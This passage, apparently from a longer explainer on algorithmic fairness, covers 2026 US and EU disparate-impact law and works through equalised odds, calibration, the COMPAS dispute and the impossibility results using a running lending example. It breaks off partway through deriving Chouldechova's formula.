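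### The law in December 2026

The US government now opposes disparate-impact liability, but much of the law remains in place. *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order that President Trump signed on April 23, makes it federal policy to eliminate this liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" and directs agencies to give enforcement low priority. It also directs the attorney general to examine whether federal law overrides state laws that impose such liability.

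Agencies have since removed the theory from their rules. The Justice Department did so in December 2025 for Title VI, the statute that covers recipients of federal funds. In 2026 the consumer bureau changed its credit rule. The Transportation Department followed in June, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026), and the Education Department in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the Federal Trade Commission has also given up cases based on the theory.

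On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow employers to be held liable whether or not they likely intended to discriminate, and so push them towards racial quotas. The Office would keep the three steps but make each much easier for employers. Tests and background checks would count as job-related if they had any plausible connection to the job, and an alternative would have to match the original practice in cost as well as results. The lender's alternative model might pass that last test, since it loses no money on the loans, but the case would rarely reach that step.

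Former agency leaders replied, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, that the Supreme Court has repeatedly found the two halves of Title VII compatible and that the opinion relies on a concurrence in *Ricci* that no other justice joined. They are right about the concurrence, but the opinion also relies on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which a majority limited a similar provision of the Voting Rights Act to cases with a strong inference of intentional discrimination. The opinion does not bind courts. Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* reports that the Supreme Court has meanwhile taken up a school admissions dispute involving the role of disparate-impact evidence, and that the case could also affect employment law.

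The EEOC may soon drop the four-fifths rule. Its agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 withdrawing the guidelines that contain it, effective January 2027, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Title VII would not change, and private plaintiffs and state agencies could still sue. But employers would lose the government's instructions for proving that a test is job-related, which many had used to defend themselves.

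The law on lending is less certain because, unlike Title VII, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't explicitly mention disparate impact. Mortgage applicants have a stronger legal basis for disparate impact claims because the Supreme Court recognised them under the Fair Housing Act in 2015.

Some states have moved the other way. In July 2025 Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest over claims that included disparate impact. The state alleged that Earnest's model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants by using the average default rate at each applicant's college. New Jersey adopted detailed disparate-impact rules that December. New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish the ratio of selection rates between groups, but sets no minimum ratio.

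The leading US case on hiring software is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none of them. In July 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but let his disparate-impact claims proceed, on the theory that Workday acted as an agent of the employers. In May 2025 the judge let the age claim proceed as a nationwide collective action for applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates, but they mean that a company that sells a model, and not only the employer that uses it, may have to defend the model's selection rates in court.

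The EU's AI Act regulates the data as well as the outcome. Most systems that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants count as high-risk under the Act. Article 10 requires their providers to examine training, validation and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take steps to prevent and correct them. The article doesn't prescribe demographic parity or any other fairness criterion. It lets providers process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when they strictly need it to detect and correct bias, but they must follow safeguards, which include deleting the data afterwards. These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

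## Equal error rates: equalised odds and equal opportunity

When base rates differ between groups, even a lender that makes no mistakes violates demographic parity. Hardt and colleagues therefore proposed two criteria that such a lender would satisfy.

### The definitions

The stricter criterion is equalised odds. A decision satisfies it if, among people with the same actual outcome, the decision is statistically independent of the protected attribute: Ŷ ⊥ A | Y. When decisions and outcomes are both yes or no, two equations have to hold:

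P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b)

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = b)

The first condition requires equal true positive rates across groups, and the second requires equal false positive rates. The lender in the running example satisfies both, with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in each group.

Equal opportunity requires only the first equation. People who would repay must have the same chance of a loan in every group, but the criterion does not constrain how the lender treats people who would default. Equal opportunity therefore depends on which outcome counts as positive. If a lender codes default as Y = 1, the first equation equalises how often the lender flags defaulters across groups and does not protect creditworthy applicants.

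There is a case for keeping the second equation in lending. Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann (2021), in *Fairness in Credit Scoring*, prefer equalised odds because both kinds of mistake hurt applicants. Applicants who are wrongly refused miss an opportunity, while those who get a loan they can't repay end up in debt and find it harder to borrow later. A lender that approved 80% of the repayers in each group, but 20% of the non-repayers in group A and 60% of those in group B, would satisfy equal opportunity but leave many people in group B with debts they couldn't pay.

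A perfect predictor satisfies both equalised odds and equal opportunity, since in every group its true positive rate is 100% and its false positive rate is 0%. Hardt and colleagues add that equalised odds becomes easier to achieve as predictions improve.

### Finding the thresholds

A lender whose model fails these tests can fix the problem without retraining the model. Hardt and colleagues gave a method, known as post-processing, that changes only how the lender turns scores into decisions.

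To see how it works, suppose the lender has the same 200 applicants but its scores are less informative about group B.

| Group | Score | Applicants | Would repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 30 | 30 |
| A | 0.75 | 8 | 6 |
| A | 0.67 | 18 | 12 |
| A | 0.27 | 44 | 12 |
| B | 0.56 | 32 | 18 |
| B | 0.18 | 68 | 12 |

A default costs this lender as much as a repaid loan earns, so it sets the threshold at 0.5. In group A it approves 48 repayers and 8 defaulters, as before. In group B it approves 18 repayers and 14 defaulters, so the true positive rate there is 60% instead of 80%. The false positive rate is 20% in both groups.

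The method for equalised odds has five steps:

1. **Draw each group's ROC curve.** This curve (the name stands for "receiver operating characteristic") shows the false positive rate and true positive rate at every possible threshold. Both groups' curves run from (0, 0), where the lender refuses everyone, to (1, 1), where it approves everyone. In between, group A has the points (0, 0.5), (0.05, 0.6) and (0.2, 0.8), and group B has only (0.2, 0.6).
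2. **Add the points that randomising can reach.** A lender that tosses a coin to choose between two thresholds gets rates halfway between theirs, and a weighted coin can reach any other point on the line joining them. Together these points fill the convex hull of the curve, the smallest region without dents that contains it.
3. **Take the intersection of the hulls.** These are the pairs of rates that the lender can achieve in every group. Here group B's hull lies entirely inside group A's, so the intersection is group B's hull.
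4. **Pick the cheapest point in the intersection.** With 110 people who would default and 90 who would repay, the cost of mistakes is 110 × FPR + 90 × (1 − TPR), where the abbreviations stand for the false and true positive rates. The cheapest point is (0.2, 0.6), which costs 58. Refusing everyone costs 90 and approving everyone costs 110.
5. **Choose thresholds that produce those rates in each group.** Group B keeps its threshold of 0.5. In group A the lender approves everyone with a score of 1 and a random 20% of everyone else. On average that gives loans to 36 of the 60 repayers and 8 of the 40 defaulters.

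Equal opportunity is easier to satisfy, because only the true positive rates have to match. The lender can raise group A's threshold to 0.7 and leave group B's at 0.5, without randomising. Group A's loans then go to 36 repayers and 2 defaulters. When a score is continuous, every true positive rate corresponds to some threshold in each group, so the lender only has to find the most profitable rate.

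| | Group A: repaid / defaulted | Group B: repaid / defaulted | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 48 / 8 | 18 / 14 | 44 |
| Equal opportunity | 36 / 2 | 18 / 14 | 38 |
| Equalised odds (average) | 36 / 8 | 18 / 14 | 32 |

Profit is the number of repaid loans minus the number of defaults. Equalised odds lowers profit more because both error rates have to match across groups, and two groups' ROC curves may meet only at the ends. If they also cross elsewhere, that crossing may be a poor operating point for the lender. Without a suitable crossing, the lender has to make its decisions about the better-predicted group only as accurate as those about the worst-predicted one.

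To set this up, the lender needs to know how scores, groups and outcomes are related in past data. After that it needs only each applicant's score and group, although using the group this way may be illegal. The method also works with a model that outputs only a yes or no. *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) describes this version, in which the lender randomly reverses some decisions, with separate probabilities for approvals and refusals in each group. Here the lender would reverse 4 in 15 approvals and 1 in 15 refusals in group A, and end up with the same rates.

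Hardt and colleagues proved that this simple adjustment performs at least as well as a model trained to be fair from the start, if the scores are the best possible predictions from the features and group membership. In that case, an applicant's other features carry no further information about repayment once the score and group are known. A rule that used those features could instead approve each applicant with the average approval probability for people with the same score and group, and none of its error rates would change.

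Scores that are close to the best ones give decisions that are close to optimal. If losses lie between 0 and 1, the extra loss is at most 2√2 × d. Within each group's repayers and defaulters separately, the two scores may put different shares of people above a given threshold, and d is the largest such difference at any threshold. *Attainability and Optimality* (2022) also finds that post-processing can always attain equalised odds in yes-or-no decisions. This guarantee is weak on its own, because refusing everyone also satisfies equalised odds.

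### Who pays for poor predictions

In the example, the lender makes 40 of its 44 units of profit from group A, so it has little reason to study group B. Hardt and colleagues argue that their criteria would give it a reason to do so, because it would then bear more of the cost of poor predictions about group B.

In the example, suppose the lender could buy rent records that raised group B's true positive rate back to 80%, with the false positive rate still at 20%. Its profit would then be 50 under any of the three rules, so the records would be worth 6 under a single threshold, 12 under equal opportunity and 18 under equalised odds. Hardt and colleagues note that the incentive is especially strong under equalised odds because the loss from predicting a small group badly doesn't shrink with the size of the group.

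Firms might not respond this way. *“Un”Fair Machine Learning Algorithms* (Fu, Aseri and colleagues, 2022) models a firm that chooses how much to spend on accuracy. The firm's algorithm separates good applicants from bad ones less well in the protected group. The paper compares a law that requires the same threshold for everyone with one that requires equal opportunity.

Under equal opportunity, the firm has to turn away fairly safe applicants from the other group, accept riskier ones from the protected group, or both. It therefore gains less from accurate predictions and spends less on them. Its predictions get worse, which makes it more cautious. When lending is risky enough, both groups face higher thresholds than they would if the firm used a single threshold for everyone. The protected group then has the same chance of a loan as the other group, but a lower chance than it would have had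 under a single threshold. Fu and colleagues found much the same when they let accuracy depend on how many people in a group the firm had approved before.

The two arguments are compatible because they concern different kinds of spending. Fu and colleagues' firm chooses one level of effort, which improves predictions for everybody. Hardt and colleagues have in mind a firm that can collect better data about the people it predicts badly, like the lender with the rent records. Hardt and colleagues' argument is stronger where such data exist, and I expect that availability to vary a lot between industries.

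### The credit-score study

Hardt and colleagues tested their criteria on 301,536 TransUnion TransRisk scores from 2003. They treat these as FICO scores, the standard US measure of credit risk, which range from 300 to 850. The label was default, defined as falling at least 90 days behind on at least one account in the following 18 to 24 months. The protected attribute was race, with four groups: Asian, Black, Hispanic and white non-Hispanic.

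They imagined a lender that breaks even on people with an 82% chance of not defaulting. That is the rate at a credit score of 620, a common cutoff for prime loans. For this lender, a default costs about 4.6 times as much as a good loan earns. They then worked out the most profitable thresholds under each of five rules.

| Rule | What it requires | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | Nothing; each group has its own break-even threshold | 100% |
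| Race-blind | One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | Equal approval rates among non-defaulters | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | Equal approval rates among non-defaulters and among defaulters | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | Equal approval rates overall | 69.8% |

Under the two most profitable rules, Black people who would not default found it much harder to qualify than other non-defaulters. Under demographic parity, the pattern reversed. The equal opportunity thresholds lay between these extremes, and the rule cost the lender less than a quarter as much as demographic parity did.

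Equalised odds was expensive for the lender because the scores predicted default most accurately for white people, and the lender couldn't use that extra accuracy. The lender also lent more cautiously under equalised odds, which made loans slightly harder to get for non-defaulters of every race.

This illustration uses old data and a hypothetical lender. The label counts default on any account, while only about 2% of individual new loans at the cutoff ended in default. Hardt and colleagues chose the broader label because it shows the difference between their two criteria better, so the gap between 92.8% and 80.2% may be unusually wide. The rules' ranking by profit can also change. In the example with 200 applicants, a lender that approved the best 32 people from each group would earn 35 on average, more than it earns under equalised odds.

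### What later lending data show

In a later study of anonymised credit data on 50 million people, Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson also found that credit scores were less accurate for low-income and minority borrowers, according to Stanford HAI's *How Flawed Data Aggravates Inequality in Credit*. Their paper, *How Costly is Noise?* (2021), traces roughly half of the gap in predictive power to differences in what people's credit files contain, such as how many loans they have had and for how long. A lender can't fix that part of the gap by training a better model on the same files.

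Racial gaps in the scores themselves also remain large. *The Determinants of Credit Access in the United States* reports a gap of around 140 points between the median scores of Black and white people, larger than earlier studies found.

The cost of equal error rates varies a great deal. Kozodoi and colleagues used seven real credit data sets, with applicants under 25 as the protected group. Among the models they trained, bringing the average gap in error rates below 20 percentage points cost about 4.9% of profit, while closing it completely cost more than 35%. The method of Hardt and colleagues cut profit by 59.7% on average and left the gap about 11% wider than the unadjusted model did. One likely reason is that the protected group made up only 2% to 20% of each data set, which would have left few people from whom to estimate the group's ROC curve. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic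 Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) found that, on much larger census data, the same kind of adjustment did at least as well as every alternative tested.

All these figures treat the applicants as fixed, but loans change people's finances. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) uses the 2003 scores, for Black and white people only, to simulate lending in which repaying a loan raises a borrower's score and defaulting lowers it. It measures fairness by how often the lender refuses each group, rather than by error rates. In the simulation, a lender that gave fairness little or no weight could end up worse off than one that gave it more, because some of the borderline applicants it refused would have repaid and become better customers. The result depends on the assumed effects of loans, but it suggests that comparing only immediate profits can overstate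 the cost of fairness.

### Deciding by lottery

Under equalised odds, the 70 people in group A with scores below 1 each have a 20% chance of a loan. Someone with a score of 0.75 may be refused while someone with a score of 0.27 gets a loan. Two people with identical scores can also get different decisions, which *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) criticises. Many applicants would find it hard to accept a refusal decided by a random number.

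A lender can often avoid randomising its decisions by tolerating a small gap in error rates between groups. In an example from Cruz and Hardt, a tolerance of five percentage points is enough. The lender with 200 applicants would need a tolerance of 15 points, since its equal-opportunity thresholds leave a false positive rate of 5% in one group and 20% in the other.

Others defend randomising. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2024) gives an example under demographic parity in which a randomised rule is wrong in three-eighths of cases and the best rule without randomness is wrong more often. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes post-processing as a standard tool for equalising error rates, often as a first step before other goals. But greater overall accuracy does little for the applicant with a score of 0.75,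 and equal opportunity avoids the problem with a smaller loss of accuracy.

### Making one group worse off

Both criteria led the example's lender to refuse 12 more creditworthy people in group A, and nobody in group B gained a loan. Philosophers call this levelling down. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that it is common in fair machine learning and rarely justified.

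Their main example is a hypothetical system that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients. Its developers can flag more borderline Black patients as high risk, which catches more cancers but also leads to some unnecessary scans. At some point, further changes would reduce accuracy too much. The developers could still close the remaining gap by marking some high-risk white patients as low risk, but the system would then miss more of their cancers without benefiting any Black patients.

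Mittelstadt and colleagues explain why software tends to do this. A method that maximises accuracy while equalising a rate will change the least certain decisions, because changing those reduces accuracy the least, and both groups have such decisions. When the researchers ran standard examples from two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, the gap narrowed partly because the better-off group did worse. Developers may not notice, since they usually report only the size of the gap.

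Hardt and colleagues have a partial reply. They recommend the adjustment only when a firm can no longer invest in better features and data, and the lender's lost profit gives it a reason to invest. But the adjustment also harms the 12 people in group A, who can't improve the model. The objection is also weaker when goods are scarce. If the lender could make only a fixed number of loans, those it withheld from group A could go to group B. Mittelstadt and colleagues limit their objection to cases where one group's loss doesn't help the other.

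Their alternative is to set a minimum rate that every group must reach. A floor of 60% for the true positive rate would leave the lender's original decisions unchanged. A floor of 80% would force it to approve half of the low scorers in group B, adding 6 people who would repay and 28 who would default. Levelling up therefore also harms people when the scores are poor.

Valdrighi and colleagues compare equalising with a similar approach that aims to reduce the burden on the worst-off group. They call this approach Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls. In their model, giving more weight to Rawlsian fairness never lowers any group's acceptance rate, but giving more weight to equality can lower the better-off group's.

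### Trusting the label

Error rates are only as accurate as the recorded outcomes used to calculate them. In the running example, the lender approves 24 of group B's 30 recorded repayers, a true positive rate of 80%, the same as in group A. But suppose that 40 people in group B would really repay, and the records wrongly list 10 of them as defaulters. If the lender approves 2 of those 10, the same share as among other recorded defaulters, then it approves 26 of the 40 creditworthy people in group B, or 65%.

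Hardt and colleagues acknowledge the problem and advise users to choose reliable target variables. They point out that supervised learning needs trustworthy labels anyway and succeeds in many applications. That success offers limited reassurance, because a model trained on the faulty records would look successful when tested against the same records.

Lenders also don't know whether the people they refused would have repaid, though they can estimate it. Blattner and Nelson looked at how rejected mortgage applicants had kept up with other debts, such as car loans. This works only for people with other debts, and group B in the earlier example, where its files were empty, would have none.

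Hardt and colleagues don't treat their criteria as proof of fairness or unfairness, even when the labels are correct. They see a gap in error rates as a reason to investigate, partly because situations that seem morally different can produce identical statistics.

The decision can also change the outcome. Equal opportunity counts a refusal as a mistake only if the person would have repaid. If a refusal damages someone's finances so badly that they could no longer repay a loan, refusing them when they apply again doesn't count as a mistake. Valdrighi and colleagues show that if refusals do more damage than defaults, a lender can improve its measured record on wrongful refusals by refusing more people.

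## Scores that mean the same for every group: calibration and the COMPAS dispute

Equalised odds compares people with the same outcome, such as those in each group who repaid their loans. A lender assessing a new application doesn't know the outcome yet and has only a score. Calibration and predictive parity concern whether that score, or the decision based on it, means the same thing in every group.

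### Two definitions

A score satisfies calibration within groups if

P(Y = 1 | R = s, A = a) = s

for every score s and every group a. Of the people in group A who score 0.7, 70% would repay, and the same goes for group B.

A weaker version requires only that the repayment rate at each score be equal across groups, whatever that rate is. Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020), in *Fairness Metrics*, point out that the two versions differ only in how the scores are labelled. If people who score 0.7 repay 60% of the time in both groups, the lender can relabel that score 0.6. The weaker version suits tools that give grades instead of probabilities, such as COMPAS, which scores defendants from 1 to 10. But scores can pass even if they rank people in the wrong order. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) gives the example of a score equal to one minus the true risk.

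Predictive parity applies to decisions:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = b)

It requires the same positive predictive value in each group, so the lender in the running example fails, because its values are 86% and 63%. The names are not standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for example, uses "predictive parity" for the requirement that people with equal scores be equally likely to reoffend.

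### A calibrated score can fail predictive parity

Here is one set of scores that would lead to the lender's decisions, with a threshold of 0.5.

| Score | Group A: applicants | Group A: would repay | Group B: applicants | Group B: would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 8 | 28 | 14 |
| 0.3 | 40 | 12 | 20 | 6 |
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 42 | 0 |

The scores are calibrated within groups. In each group, half the people who score 0.5 would repay, as would 30% of those who score 0.3. Predictive parity still fails, because the mix of scores among approved applicants differs between the groups. In group A, 40 of the 56 approved applicants have the top score, compared with 10 of the 38 in group B.

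In the first version of *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016), a paper about COMPAS, Alexandra Chouldechova wrote that a calibrated score must have equal positive predictive values across groups once someone applies a threshold. This is true if there are only two possible scores, but not in general. She corrected the claim in a revised version (Chouldechova, 2017).

To achieve predictive parity, this lender would have to treat people with the same score differently. It could keep its decisions for group A unchanged and approve only 14 people in group B: the 10 who score 1 and 4 of the 28 who score 0.5. On average, 12 of those 14 would repay, or 86%. But the lender would then refuse the other 24 people in group B who score 0.5 while approving everyone in group A with that score.

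Economists call the underlying problem inframarginality. The average repayment rate among approved applicants depends on both the lender's threshold and how far above it the applicants are. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, therefore object to judging lenders by their borrowers' default rates. Even a lender that estimated every risk perfectly and used one threshold for everyone would usually see different default rates in groups with different risks.

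### Why equal scores should mean equal risks

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, give a practical argument for calibration. Suppose a score of 0.5 meant a 60% chance of repayment in group A and a 40% chance in group B. A lender that breaks even at 50% would make money by approving people with that score in group A and refusing them in group B. If the score is calibrated, knowing an applicant's group adds nothing to the prediction, so the lender has no incentive to treat people with the same score differently by group. Some philosophers argue that fairness itself requires calibration.

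COMPAS is not calibrated by sex. In Broward County, Florida, fewer than half of the women who scored 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men, according to *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*. A woman with a 7 was about as likely to reoffend as a man with a 5. Some judges reportedly respond by mentally discounting women's scores.

Coots and colleagues found a similar problem in about 80,000 personal loans arranged by a US online lending platform. They used Gary Becker's idea that if a lender prices risk correctly, its loans to each group should be about equally profitable. Loans to women returned 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%, which suggests that women were paying too much for their level of risk. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7%, less than the 8.3% to 8.8% for other racial groups, so their terms were relatively favourable.

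The platform withheld its own risk score, so Coots and colleagues trained a model on the same features. Their model overestimated women's risk and underestimated Black borrowers' risk. Adding race and sex to the model would correct both errors, but fair lending law prohibits this. The study's figures are somewhat uncertain because the platform had to infer race and sex from borrowers' names.

### What a calibrated score can hide

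Now suppose the lender ignores everything about its applicants except which of two neighbourhoods they live in. Each applicant's score is the repayment rate in their neighbourhood.

| | Group A: applicants | Group A: would repay | Group B: applicants | Group B: would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North (score 0.7) | 80 | 56 | 20 | 14 |
| South (score 0.2) | 20 | 4 | 80 | 16 |

The base rates are still 60% and 30%, and the scores are perfectly calibrated. At a threshold of 0.5, predictive parity holds too, because 70% of approved applicants would repay in both groups. Yet the lender refuses 16 of the 30 people in group B who would repay, and only 4 of the 60 in group A. With the more detailed scores it refused 6 and 12.

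This is redlining, and neither criterion detects it. A lender that wants to exclude group B can do so by ignoring useful information. If a default costs as much as a repaid loan earns, ignoring that information lowers the lender's profit from 50 to 40, so a lender that cares only about money would use it. One with the kind of prejudice Becker described might accept the loss. *Tracking and Improving Information in the Service of Fairness* (2019) also cautions against relying on calibration, with the example of a lender that requires at least a 0.7 chance of repayment. The lender here could adopt that threshold without changing any decisions.

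Comparing the true positive rates, which are 93% and 47%, would expose the problem. An auditor could also ask what information the lender had but didn't use.

The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a related objection from the philosopher Hu. A person belongs to many groups, and a score can't be calibrated for all of them unless it is perfectly accurate. In the southern neighbourhood, a score of 0.2 means the same for groups A and B, but probably not for people with and without steady jobs.

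### The COMPAS dispute

In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, made by Northpointe, was biased against Black defendants. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. The reporters obtained the scores of people assessed in Broward County in 2013 and 2014, kept only those assessed before trial, and matched them with criminal records. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending and a score of 5 or more as higher risk.

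Chouldechova's reanalysis uses the same data on 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants. The positive outcome is now a bad one, a new arrest, so a false positive is a defendant who had a higher-risk score but no new arrest.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |
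| Reoffended, among those rated low risk | 35% | 29% |

ProPublica emphasised the error rates. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have a higher-risk score. Among those who did reoffend, white people were much more likely than Black people to have a low score.

Northpointe replied that the right test was predictive parity, which COMPAS roughly satisfied. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, preferred a form of calibration taken from professional standards for educational and psychological tests. They found that 73% of white and 75% of Black defendants in the high-risk category were rearrested, as were 53% and 56% in the medium category. Once they accounted for score, age and sex, race made no statistically significant difference to the prediction.

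The match was only approximate. The gap between 35% and 29% in the low-risk category is too large to be due to chance, but that category covers scores from 1 to 4, and white defendants had more of the lowest scores. The gap could arise even if each score meant the same for both races, just as the lender's calibrated scores failed predictive parity. Black defendants were also rearrested slightly more often than white defendants with the same rating, so the gap is not evidence that COMPAS exaggerated their risk of arrest.

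Flores and colleagues' other objections seem weaker. They criticised ProPublica for combining the medium and high categories. But when they counted only high scores as positive, the false positive rates were 14% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, a larger ratio than with the categories combined. They also objected that Northpointe had designed these scores for people on probation or parole, not for defendants awaiting trial. That is at least as much a criticism of Broward County, which was using the scores before trial.

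Differences in criminal records don't fully explain the gap in false positives either. Chouldechova looked at defendants who did not reoffend and adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge. The odds of a higher-risk score were still 1.72 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, down from about 2.6 times without the adjustment.

Both sides' main findings were correct. ProPublica had shown that among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants were more likely than white defendants to have received a higher-risk score. Its critics had shown that a given score meant roughly the same chance of rearrest for both races. Chouldechova proved that an imperfect tool with equal predictive values can't also have equal error rates when base rates differ between groups, so some conflict was unavoidable.

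ProPublica had not shown that COMPAS overestimated Black defendants' risk of rearrest, and ProPublica's critics had not shown that the tool was fair. Flores and colleagues found that a randomly chosen reoffender had a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender about 70% of the time in each race. But the redlining lender's scores would also do almost equally well in both groups on that test, with 67% in group A and 69% in group B, counting ties as half. Neither analysis examined which defendants judges detained.

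Both sides also measured recorded reoffending rather than actual reoffending. Chouldechova cites FBI figures in which police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police are more likely to catch offenders from one group, both error rates and calibration could be misleading.

ProPublica's data also contained a processing error that inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%, according to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019). The 51% and 39% are therefore probably too high as well. The error distorts the predictive values, which depend on the mix of reoffenders and non-reoffenders, but it barely affects the false positive and false negative rates, because each is calculated among people with the same outcome.

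### Fair tests in the 1960s and 1970s

Flores and colleagues used a method similar to one from a much older dispute. After the Civil Rights Act of 1964, US researchers began to ask whether tests for colleges and jobs discriminated against Black applicants. Cleary (1966), in *Test Bias*, called a test biased if its predictions were consistently too high or too low for members of a group. She compared the predictions of the SAT, a college admissions test, with students' grades at three integrated colleges. At two, the relationship between scores and grades did not differ significantly between Black and white students. At the third, the test predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned.

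Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that this overlooked how colleges and employers used the scores. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018) explain in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* that he wanted the ratio of people selected to people who would succeed to be the same in each group. The lender makes 56 loans in group A, where 60 people would repay, and 38 in group B, where 30 would. The ratios are 0.93 and 1.27, so by Thorndike's criterion the lender favours group B, even though it approves fewer people there.

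The same year, Richard Darlington expressed the rival criteria as correlations, which made them easier to compare. Each criterion implies a different "fair" correlation between test scores and group membership. Suppose the correlation with success is 0.2 for group membership and 0.5 for test scores.

| Criterion | Fair correlation between score and group | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Cleary's | 0.2 ÷ 0.5 | 0.4 |
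| Thorndike's | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Score unrelated to group among people with the same outcome | 0.2 × 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Score unrelated to group | 0 | 0 |

Cleary's criterion is close to calibration, while the last two resemble equalised odds and demographic parity. Darlington proved that Cleary's and Thorndike's criteria agree only if the test is perfect or group membership is uncorrelated with success. The disagreement grows as tests get worse. If the correlation between scores and success were 0.25, Cleary's criterion would give 0.8 and the one resembling equalised odds 0.05. Thorndike's always falls between those two, but Darlington doubted that psychometricians would adopt it as a compromise, because they are "not in the habit of agreeing on important definitions" that way.

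Other researchers soon described more of the modern criteria. In 1973 Nancy Cole proposed requiring equal true positive rates across groups, which is now called equal opportunity, and Robert Linn discussed equal positive predictive values without endorsing them. By 1976 some researchers were arguing that each criterion reflects different values and that no one can choose between them on statistical grounds alone. Work on the criteria largely stopped soon afterwards. Cole wrote in 2001 that the research had produced no generally agreed way to tell whether a test is fair.

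## Why the criteria cannot all hold at once

The lender in the running example satisfies equalised odds but fails demographic parity and predictive parity. No imperfect model could satisfy all three criteria here, because the two groups repay at different rates, 60% and 30%. The proofs use little more than fractions, and they apply to human loan officers as much as to algorithms.

### Demographic parity and equalised odds

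The people a lender approves are a mix of those who would repay and those who would default. If p is a group's base rate, and TPR and FPR are its true and false positive rates, then

selection rate = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

For group A this is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56, and for group B it is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38. Under equalised odds, TPR and FPR are the same in both groups, so subtracting one equation from the other gives

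gap in selection rates = (TPR − FPR) × gap in base rates

For this lender, the gap is 0.6 × 0.3, or 18 percentage points. Demographic parity requires the gap to be zero, which happens only if the base rates are equal or TPR equals FPR. If TPR equals FPR, someone who would default is as likely to get a loan as someone who would repay, so the lender's decisions are no better than random selection at telling them apart.

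McNamara (2019), in *Equalized Odds Implies Partially Equalized Outcomes Under Realistic Assumptions*, concludes from this equation that equalised odds always makes the selection gap smaller than the base-rate gap if the model is useful but imperfect. This is because TPR − FPR for such a model lies between 0 and 1. Under equalised odds, improving the model widens the selection gap and so moves the lender further from demographic parity. With a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%, the selection gap would be 24 points, and with perfect predictions it would be 30.

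Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, cover lenders that meet neither criterion exactly. For yes-or-no decisions, their result implies that in each group

TPR − FPR ≤ (selection gap + error gap) ÷ base-rate gap

where the error gap is the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates. The running lender is exactly at this limit, since 0.6 = (0.18 + 0) ÷ 0.3. To reach demographic parity and still separate repayers from defaulters as well as before, it would have to accept an error gap of at least 18 points. For example, it could approve 71% of repayers and 11% of defaulters in group A, and 89% and 29% in group B, which makes both selection rates 47%. Alternatively, it could keep its error rates equal and refuse a random half of all applicants unseen. That would halve the selection gap, but also halve TPR − FPR.

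Matsui Smola and Smola also used two income datasets and the COMPAS data to test methods that try to remove group information from a model's features. No method could exceed the limit, but most fell well short of it, giving up more predictive power than the conflict required.

### Predictive parity and equal error rates

The proof for predictive parity starts by counting the people a lender approves. True positives make up a share p × (1 − FNR) of a group, where FNR is the false negative rate, or 1 − TPR. False positives make up a share (1 − p) × FPR. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of approved people who are true positives, so there are (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV false positives for every true positive:

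(1 − PPV)/PPV = (1 − p) × FPR / (p × (1 − FNR))

Solving for FPR gives Chouldechova's formula:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

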